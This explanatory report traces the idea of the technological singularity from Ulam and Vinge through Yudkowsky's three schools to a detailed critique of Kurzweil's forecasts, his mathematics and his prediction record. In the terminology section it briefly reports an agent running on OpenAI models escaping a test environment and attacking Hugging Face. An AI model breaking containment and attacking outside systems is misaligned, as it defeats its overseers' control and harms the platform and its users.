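# Transhumanism, the technological singularity, and the dispute over dystopian framings of advanced AI

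## What "singularity", "transhumanism" and "dystopian framing" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change so fast or so deep that nobody can foresee what life will be like afterwards. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and the best-known advocate of both ideas, expects AI to match people by 2029 and people to merge with computers by 2045. Other writers expect much the same progress in AI but predict that it will lead to human extinction. Dystopian framing means presenting advanced AI chiefly as a threat of extinction, lost human control or permanent oppression. Critics of that framing say that it misdirects public fear and public policy, and many of them say the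 same of Kurzweil's promises.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to point to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers usually credit the remark to von Neumann. Ulam gives the conversation a single sentence, with no date, and does not say who chose the word, although he puts another of von Neumann's remarks in quotation marks just before it. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. A page later, Ulam writes that von Neumann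 had also thought a calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, and had been wrong.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave "singularity" its present sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He saw four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, a computer interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

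He expected a rupture because of an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can run through the consequences of an action in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster than humans do would open a similar gap between itself and them, and could build a still more intelligent successor in less time than it had taken to build.

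Vinge predicted in his abstract that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ran out in 2023, and no system of that year exceeded people in every area, so that forecast failed. In the body of the essay he gave a wider range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still a few years away. If the singularity never came, he expected that hardware would have leveled off early in the twenty-first century because engineers could not automate its growing complexity, and that the world would have very powerful machines that never woke up.

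### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different claims. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded. For each school he gave a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of *accelerating change* holds that people expect too little change because they assume the future will bring roughly as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, when in fact each advance in technology speeds up later ones. A stronger version claims that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate of this school.

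Vinge's *event horizon* school is named after the boundary of a black hole, from which no light escapes. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that a world with better minds will differ in kind from this one. The strong version of the claim is that predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level.

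An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence, so each gain helps to bring about the next. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, the process stops after about ten improvements in all, but if it is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit. Yudkowsky listed himself among the proponents of this view, along with the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that could start such a process.

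Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That contradicts both the horizon claim, that no one can predict what happens after that point, and the explosion claim, that progress would then outpace the old trend.

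Someone can therefore hold one strong claim and reject the others. Kurzweil comes close to doing so with accelerating change, since he predicts dates from smooth curves and describes life beyond the horizon. Vinge does not fit the horizon claim alone, because he also believed in a runaway. The clearest case is a hypothetical biologist who thinks that slow and irregular research will one day produce a few people of superhuman intellect, that these people will find it no easier to produce the next generation, and that nobody today can guess what they will want. Yudkowsky is the example for the explosion. He does not require the ascent to be smooth, and he has since predicted that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, which is a forecast of what lies beyond the supposed horizon. The chess example allows for such forecasts, because a spectator who cannot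 name Deep Blue's next move can still bet, with good reason, that Deep Blue will win.

The distinction also divided people within the same camp. When Kurzweil's plan for a "Singularity University" became public in 2009, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov complained that the rival meanings had made the word useless. According to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*, he placed himself closer to the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools than to Kurzweil's accelerating change school.

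In 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun, but they meant different things by it. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors that the world had entered it on 1 January, while conceding that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was that the number of companies incorporating through one of Stripe's products had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year. This is at most accelerating change, and it does not meet Vinge's test for a singularity. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Semafor that on his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in". That definition lacks the premises and conclusion that Yudkowsky had asked of a thesis.

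Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) comes closest to the intelligence explosion, defining the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. According to the article, the loop is still incomplete because people choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a gradual transformation that starts while people are in control and daily life seems normal. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts this with an unmistakable break, which he attributes to Kurzweil, though it fits Vinge better under Yudkowsky's classification. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst he interviewed, set a stricter test than any of these, requiring AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Jackson thought the test was not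 met even in July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut it down.

### The other basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on which people (an average adult or a leading professional) and which tasks, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines it.

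*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Excelling in one field is not enough. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* gives the example of a calculator, which beats its owner at arithmetic but is not more intelligent. Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks used in current AI, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). The proof, if it holds, would show superhuman ability in one field. Driving is a fair further test only if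 the definition covers physical skill as well as intellectual work.

American officials now use "superintelligence" in a much wider sense. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old one, including systems that nobody considers more intelligent than people. A marketing professor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* objected that the phrase already meant an intellect far beyond humans in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The rest of this report uses "superintelligence" only in that older, narrower sense.

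*Transhumanism* is a view about what people may and should do, whereas claims about a singularity are predictions about what will happen. Someone who wants anti-ageing drugs is a transhumanist even if they think superhuman AI is centuries away. Both ideas involve the *posthuman*, a being descended from humans or made by them whose capacities far exceed any present human's. Vinge at first hoped that enhancing people would be a safer route to the posthuman era than building machines, but he ended up unsure. He wrote that enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite, and that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

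An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if everyone survived it, but a war that killed hundreds of millions would not if the survivors could rebuild. Many critics of the dystopian framing would rather discuss *present harms*, the damage that AI already does or is close to doing, such as bias, misinformation, surveillance and job loss.

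### Framing, and three questions that people run together

Framing is the choice of which features of a subject to put first, and it influences judgement even when nobody disputes the facts. In a November 2026 post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. He also wrote that he strongly believed the industry could build a technology that gave everyone more agency. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* opens with a technological point of no return and a potentially existential threat, and includes Wang's hope several paragraphs later. An editor at a business magazine could have put the hope first without changing the quotations.

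Single words can also frame AI. The Tom's Guide article argues that people who hear a chatbot described as superintelligent may check its answers less carefully and let it act for them more readily. This is a plausible conjecture, but no measurements support it.

Whether radical change will happen, whether it would be good, and how people ought to talk about it are separate questions. Trends in what AI systems can do help answer the first. The second can't be settled by those trends alone, because it depends partly on values, including views about what makes a life worth living and who should decide. For the third, the relevant evidence is how the choice of words affects what readers fear and what governments then do.

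People on every side treat evidence about one question as if it answered another. Altman declared in a single interview that the singularity had come and that it would be hugely positive for the world, but evidence that models are improving quickly doesn't show that the outcome will be good. Sceptics make a similar mistake when they argue that the danger is small because frightening talk advertises a company's product. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Whether or not OpenAI gained from the publicity, its agent had broken out of the test environment. Vinge separated these questions more than most of his successors have. He was confident that the singularity would come if it was possible at all, listed both extinction and immortality among its possible results, and thought the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of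 good and evil".

### Who shares which premises

The table sorts people separately by forecast and by attitude, rather than dividing them into optimists and pessimists as is usual. Besides Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, it includes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI development to go faster. It also includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology that will take decades to spread, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who regard the pursuit of AGI as an ideological project and worry about the harm it does now.

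| | Mainly hopes | Mainly fears |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects radical change soon** | Kurzweil; Andreessen | Yudkowsky |
| **Doubts radical change soon** | Narayanan and Kapoor | Gebru and Torres |

Kurzweil is hopeful and Yudkowsky fearful, and they disagree about whether people can steer the process, but both believe that machines will surpass human minds and that this will decide the future of the species. A good argument that AI progress must soon slow down would therefore weaken both their positions, but not those in the bottom row. Narayanan, Kapoor, Gebru and Torres, who are in that row, all reject the shared forecast but agree on little else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring large benefits at the pace institutions can absorb it, while Gebru and Torres fear companies and their owners more than machines.

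Some of these placements are approximate. Andreessen expects AI to transform medicine and the economy, but he dismisses the idea that a machine could come to want anything, so he has less in common with Yudkowsky than Kurzweil has. Other people belong in both columns. According to Kahn, Altman and Musk have each described merging with computers as humanity's only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. They share Kurzweil's proposal, but their reasons for it are much closer to Yudkowsky's.

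## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

Engineers use computers to design better computers, and Kurzweil thinks that loops of this kind make technological progress speed up. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, turned the idea into a dated forecast. He developed it at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and updated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The argument has five premises:

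1. Information technologies improve exponentially, because people use each generation of tools to build the next.
2. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, engineers replace it with another, and the exponential growth continues.
3. Cheap computers will therefore match the processing capacity of the human brain early in this century.
4. Software with the full range of human abilities will follow, chiefly because scientists will learn how the brain works and copy its methods.
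5. People will merge with this machine intelligence, and by 2045 the combination will vastly exceed human intelligence as it is now.

Kurzweil can support his claims about hardware with a century of data on the price of computing. The claim that hardware will match the brain also depends on an estimate of what neurons do. His claims about software and about humans merging with machines are predictions of future discoveries, which price trends cannot establish.

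### The law and its evidence

Kurzweil uses "returns" to mean the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of an evolutionary process, and he counts technology as such a process. He argues that returns grow exponentially because each stage supplies better methods for the next. He also argues that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

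His main data come from 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines that tabulated the 1890 United States census. For each he plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. By his reckoning, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines belong to five successive "paradigms", or basic methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law covers.

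The human genome project is Kurzweil's favourite example of how people misjudge such trends. He says that in 1990, sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or more. But if output doubles every year, the total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths, so the genome is finished in the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

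Kurzweil then extends the law from measured quantities to progress in general. He holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460). If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000. A larger problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring progress. Kurzweil says that evolution increases "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose, and that a simpler theory can contain more order than a complicated one. This definition may be sensible, but it gives no way to measure order, so the general law is much less secure than the record of computer prices.

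### The six epochs

Kurzweil places computing within a six-epoch history of the universe. In the first epoch (physics and chemistry), atoms and molecules hold information in their structure. In the second (biology), DNA stores it, and in the third, brains do. In the fourth (technology), people put information into hardware and software designs. The singularity begins with the fifth, in which technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, "The Universe Wakes Up", this mostly nonbiological intelligence spreads outward from Earth.

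Kurzweil intends the scheme to show that acceleration is older than computer chips, since each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before. Complex animals took billions of years to evolve from the first cells, but *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands to appear. The last two epochs are predictions, though, and listing them after four that organize past events does not make them more likely.

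### Matching the brain, then programming it

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023. By 2005 he thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce what the brain's regions do, but that simulating the complicated behaviour inside every neuron would take about 10¹⁹. The lowest estimates he discussed were near 10¹⁴.

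The extremes differ by a factor of 100,000, but Kurzweil replies that an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by only a few years. If computing power doubles every year, a thousand-fold error moves it by ten years. This defence is sound as long as the exponential growth continues, but if growth slows, the same error moves the date further.

In both the essay and the 2005 book, Kurzweil calls brain-scale computing hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he says reverse engineering the brain is the most compelling route to the software. Scientists would scan the brain in ever finer detail, eventually with blood-cell-sized robots inside its capillaries, and turn the results into working models, region by region.

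Kurzweil cited some early successes in simulating the brain. In one, researchers at the University of Texas simulated part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement, with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections. They tested it on a standard learning task, in which a subject learns to blink at a tone that has been repeatedly paired with a puff of air. After some tuning, the simulation matched results from people and animals reasonably well. When the researchers deleted parts of the network, it failed much as rabbits with damaged cerebellums do. This is good evidence that scientists can model one unusually uniform region at small scale, but a whole brain has about ten million times as many neurons as the simulation and far more varied wiring.

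### The mathematics

Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

V = aW  
dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = abW. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, and the solution is an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time:

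W(t) = W₀e^(abt)

Next he lets the resources spent on computing, N, grow exponentially too, at a rate r. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, so that dW/dt = ke^(rt)W, where k collects the constants. The solution is

W(t) = W₀ exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially, and its doubling time keeps shrinking. The formula Kurzweil printed for this case reduces to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly. This appears to be an algebra mistake, since his assumptions do yield a double exponential.

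The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows in exact proportion to computing power. If discoveries get harder to make, so that knowledge grows only with the square root of W, then with constant resources W eventually increases as t² rather than exponentially. If knowledge grows with the square of W instead, the solution is W₀/(1 − kW₀t), which becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kW₀). Kurzweil's model lies between these cases. He calls his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, but he doesn't show that they come at a steady rate.

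Neither of Kurzweil's curves reaches infinity at a finite date. He accepts this, writing in 2001 that "the growth rates remain finite", though so large that progress will look like a rupture to unenhanced people. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explained to the writer Kevin Kelly that the singularity metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon, not a point of infinite density. So the equations cannot give a date for the singularity.

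### How he chose 2045

Kurzweil got the date by comparing the computing capacity that people will build in a year with the capacity of all human brains. He assumes ten billion brains that each perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10²⁶ in total, and world spending of a trillion dollars a year on computing.

| | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Capacity built in a year for $1 trillion | Compared with all human brains |
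|---|---|---|---|
| **Early 2030s** | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | equal |
| **Mid-2040s** | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil does not place the singularity in the early 2030s, because merely matching human intelligence is not yet "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He thinks a billion-fold advantage is, and "for that reason" he set the date at 2045. The mathematics does not determine this threshold, and a threshold of one thousand would have given an earlier year.

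The table also requires very fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, one every five months. Kurzweil mentions that specialised chips and idle machines on the internet might raise the earlier figure to 10²⁰. That would still leave twenty doublings, one every eight months, whereas the fastest pace in his historical data was one a year. He relies on the double exponential here. The curve he fitted in 2001 to twentieth-century machines has a doubling time of about fourteen months in 2000 and about eight in 2045. That year he expected $1,000 to match all human brains around 2049, a few years later than in the book.

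### What a million-fold gain would take

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of Kurzweil, quotes his promise that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. In his 2024 book, quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he wrote that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". The two figures may be compatible, because the billion compares the total computing capacity of machines with that of people, while the millions seem to describe the enlargement of a single mind. In an essay reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil (2020, *celebrating*) says that a person will have "a hundred trillion times a million" connections instead of a hundred trillion.

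If the computing a dollar buys doubles steadily every sixteen months from 2024, hardware alone would not provide a million-fold gain by 2045. It would double 15.75 times in those 252 months, a gain of roughly 55,000-fold. A million-fold gain takes about twenty doublings, which at this pace would come around 2050. To reach it by 2045, the doubling time would have to fall to between twelve and thirteen months.

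Kurzweil could also argue that people will make up the eighteenfold shortfall by spending eighteen times as much, or by writing programs that get about 15% more out of the same hardware each year. Both are plausible. The double exponential would do much more than close the gap, since the curve fitted in 2001 rises about a hundred-million-fold between 2024 and 2045. But the same curve gives a doubling time of sixteen months for the early 1990s. If the doubling time is now a constant sixteen months, the second exponential, on which the original date of 2045 depended, has disappeared.

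The other assumptions in the million-fold claim are harder to defend. The first is that an affordable machine could already do a brain's work in 2024. The claim needs this because the hardware gain starts from the machines of 2024, while an extended mind starts from a brain. The second is that engineers can connect the added computing to a person closely enough for it to count as part of that person's mind, a problem for the later section on merging. The third is that a million times as much computing means a million times as much mind. The best circuits went from about 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of some 33 million-fold, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent by any ordinary measure.

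In a January 2026 interview, Kurzweil reportedly spoke of a thousand-fold gain. A thousand-fold increase in hardware takes only ten doublings, which would be complete by about 2037 at a pace of one every sixteen months. If he means the same quantity as in the 2024 book, he has cut his forecast by a factor of at least a thousand without changing the date. He may mean something else, such as a gain in what people can do, which would be more meaningful but can't be predicted from a hardware curve.

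### S-curves and chosen milestones

Kurzweil argues that the long exponential growth of technology is a chain of S-curves. Critics have long said that this growth will end, as it does for rabbits that multiply on a new continent until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil agrees about any single technology. Each paradigm, he says, grows slowly at first, then explosively, then levels off. As it levels off, money moves into alternatives, and one of them begins a new S-curve. For example, transistors were already selling in portable radios when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes further and still hold the vacuum.

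Kurzweil believes the physical limit on computation is very far off. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This refutes the claim that physics forbids the growth Kurzweil expects by 2045. But it doesn't show that engineers will find a practical successor to each computing technology when they need one, and such a replacement has happened only four times in the history of computing.

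Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, extends this objection by arguing that the whole chain may be the lower half of one larger S-curve. The data can hardly rule this out, because an exponential and an S-curve that start together differ by 11% when the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and by a factor of two when it has reached half. On a chart that covers many powers of ten, a factor of two is barely visible. A good exponential fit to the past is therefore weak evidence about when growth will slow.

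Modis also objects to the milestones Kurzweil uses to extend the trend back before computing. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted the time from each major event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, from the origin of life, two billion years before the next milestone, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

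The choice of events can produce such a line without any acceleration in the world. Suppose a historian covers recent events in more detail than distant ones, listing one from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on. Each gap is then nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, and the points form a perfect line. If the line is extended, the gaps shrink to nothing at the date the chart is drawn, whether that is 2005 or 1905. Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists of key events, most of them compiled by people with no stake in his theory. This answers the objection that he picked the events himself, but all fifteen lists may still share a bias towards recent events.

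### The end of Moore's law

In 2001, before most of his critics raised the point, Kurzweil conceded that Moore's law would die "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, with carbon nanotubes as a leading candidate, and thought a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

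Computing power has kept growing since the classic form of Moore's law ended, as Kurzweil predicted, but engineers have mostly extended the fifth paradigm instead of moving to a sixth. Chipmakers stack some components, but no nanotube computer has displaced silicon, and today's AI systems are still trained on silicon chips. These machines are fast because they carry out huge numbers of simple operations in parallel, a direction Kurzweil noted in 2005 when Intel began putting several processors on one chip.

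For the years after 2000, Kurzweil's projection also switches from counting ordinary computer instructions to counting the simpler operations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. He estimated that the switch was worth about six years of progress. The choice is reasonable if those are the operations intelligence needs, but the gain from changing units can happen only once, and a chart that combines both units makes the trend look smoother than it was.

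### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the premise about software in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045, because it would take a massive acceleration of a science that had barely begun. They called the obstacle a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the brain's neural structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because they keep finding more variation in it.

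Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. The book contains an answer to Allen. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Only slightly more than half of that describes the brain at the start of life. Most of the brain's apparent complexity must therefore come from repeated patterns and from learning. For example, the genome specifies the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times.

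This is a good reply to the claim that the brain's design is endlessly complicated, but a weaker one to Allen and Greaves, who doubted that scientists would understand it soon. A short set of instructions can produce behaviour that takes decades to explain, and knowing their size in bytes does not help anyone understand them.

Cannon (2011) gave a different answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system they do not understand. Events have since supported the general point, though not through scanning. Today's AI systems learned language, mathematics and programming by training on enormous quantities of data, and their builders did not need a theory of the brain. This is closest to creating an equivalent from scratch, the last of the three routes in Allen and Greaves's argument. Kurzweil had mentioned something like it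 in 2001, when he wrote about training large neural networks and having computers read the world's literature, but he found copying the brain more compelling.

The complexity brake is therefore a much weaker objection to human-level AI than it was, but it is as strong as before against the merger. A company can train a language model without knowing how the cortex stores a memory, but engineers would need to know a good deal about how a particular person's brain stores memories to extend that person's memory with outside hardware.

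### Cheap computing and the demand for it

An economist could accept all of Kurzweil's hardware forecasts and still doubt that they would transform life. In *Singularity draft review*, John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), took the book's central claim to be that computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology are accelerating towards an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human, and he was unpersuaded. In an earlier post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), he had written that Kurzweil lost him on biotechnology, where Kurzweil offered his own regime of pills and supplements as a cure for middle age. If computing becomes vastly cheaper, its effect on the economy also depends on whether people find enough valuable uses for the extra capacity.

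In Kurzweil's equations, double-exponential growth requires spending on computing to rise exponentially. His law assumes that it will, because people put more resources into computing as it becomes more cost-effective. In his 2005 book he put annual spending at about $100 billion and expected it to reach $1 trillion by 2030, a rise of roughly 10% a year. But if spending rises tenfold while capacity rises a million-fold, people pay a hundred-thousandth as much for each calculation. Part of that fall is a real gain to buyers, who pay far less for computing they would have bought even at the old price. The rest reflects uses that nobody would have paid for at that price, such as sharper video in an advertisement.

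The growth figures so far support the doubters. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the American economy kept to its usual trend from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. These figures are evidence against the idea that cheaper computing is enough to speed up the whole economy. They do not show what will happen if machines take over most skilled work, because until 2024 nearly all computing was still a tool used by human workers, whose numbers and working hours grow much more slowly than computing power.

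## How Kurzweil's predictions have fared

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions about life in 2009 and about a hundred about 2019. Both dates have passed, so people can check how well his method works over ten and twenty years. Kurzweil puts his success rate for 2009 at around 90%. Independent volunteers put it between 30% and 42%, and put his success rate for 2019 at about a quarter.

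### The scores

Kurzweil has scored his own predictions twice. Early in 2010, Michael Anissimov listed seven of the 2009 predictions that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, a science journalist, reported this exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* and calculated a success rate of 94.4%. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published that October, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

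Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford, organised a more independent test. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer rated the statements in a random order, so nobody could choose the easy or absurd ones. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer rated all 172 and so supplied about a third of the 531 ratings. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated the predictions more harshly. Armstrong and his co-authors trust its ratings less because that exercise was neither random nor blind.

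Armstrong repeated the test in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and about half false, and could not decide on 10%. Armstrong asked them to judge the predictions against the world of 2019 because the pandemic had since moved most meetings and classes online. Kurzweil had predicted both changes, but he had expected better technology to cause them.

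| Who judged | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kurzweil, early 2010** | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| **Kurzweil, October 2010** | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| **Armstrong's nine volunteers** | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| **Second volunteer group** | 172 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| **Armstrong's 34 volunteers** | 105 about 2019 | 24% | about 65% |

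The fall from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil's forecasts become less accurate the further ahead he predicts, as anyone's would. The comparison is rough because different people judged different statements.

### Why the scores differ

Much of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He scores this as correct, citing phones carried in shirt pockets, tiny music players clipped to sleeves, and some undergarments with health monitors woven in. He argues that any computer serving an individual is a personal computer, whatever shops call it, and that "commonly" does not mean "always".

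Rennie agrees about the sizes and shapes, and for the sake of argument he counts phones and chip-enabled credit cards as computers. But the book also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, connected by a network, and almost nobody did. A phone in a pocket is also not embedded in clothing. The prediction is true on Kurzweil's reading, but on Rennie's only the first part is right.

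Kurzweil reads "embedded" loosely but takes another of his predictions literally, and each reading lets him count the prediction as correct. He had predicted computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. When a critic marked this false, he replied that he had never said such displays would be common, so a few military and commercial models were enough.

A loose reading can make a prediction true but worthless. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to fit into people's clothes and surroundings. IEEE Spectrum points out that if smartphones fulfil that prediction, it had come true before he made it, since the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones came out in 2002.

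The number of predictions also depends on where the assessor divides the text. In January Kurzweil counted 108 predictions about 2009, and in October he counted 147. Armstrong counted 172. Kurzweil predicted in one passage that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* marked the first half false and the second half true. If the halves count as separate predictions, Kurzweil scores 50% on them because he was right that local roads would stay mostly conventional.

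The statements are also not independent of one another. If chips get faster, predictions about laptops, supercomputers and speech recognition all become more likely to come true, so 172 statements provide far fewer than 172 separate tests. This dependence can also lower Kurzweil's score, because one mistaken assumption about virtual reality can make every statement that relies on it wrong. Predictions about virtual reality lowered his score for 2019 considerably.

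Even an agreed score would be hard to interpret without a baseline. These predictions were not coin tosses, so a rate of 42% is not worse than chance. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but random guessing is a very low standard for someone who knows the computer industry. The useful comparison would be with other informed people writing in 1999, and nobody has made it systematically. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another professional forecaster scored his own 1990s predictions about 2025 and rated 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. That total of 88% is slightly higher than Kurzweil's 86%, which suggests that forecasters tend to give their own predictions high scores.

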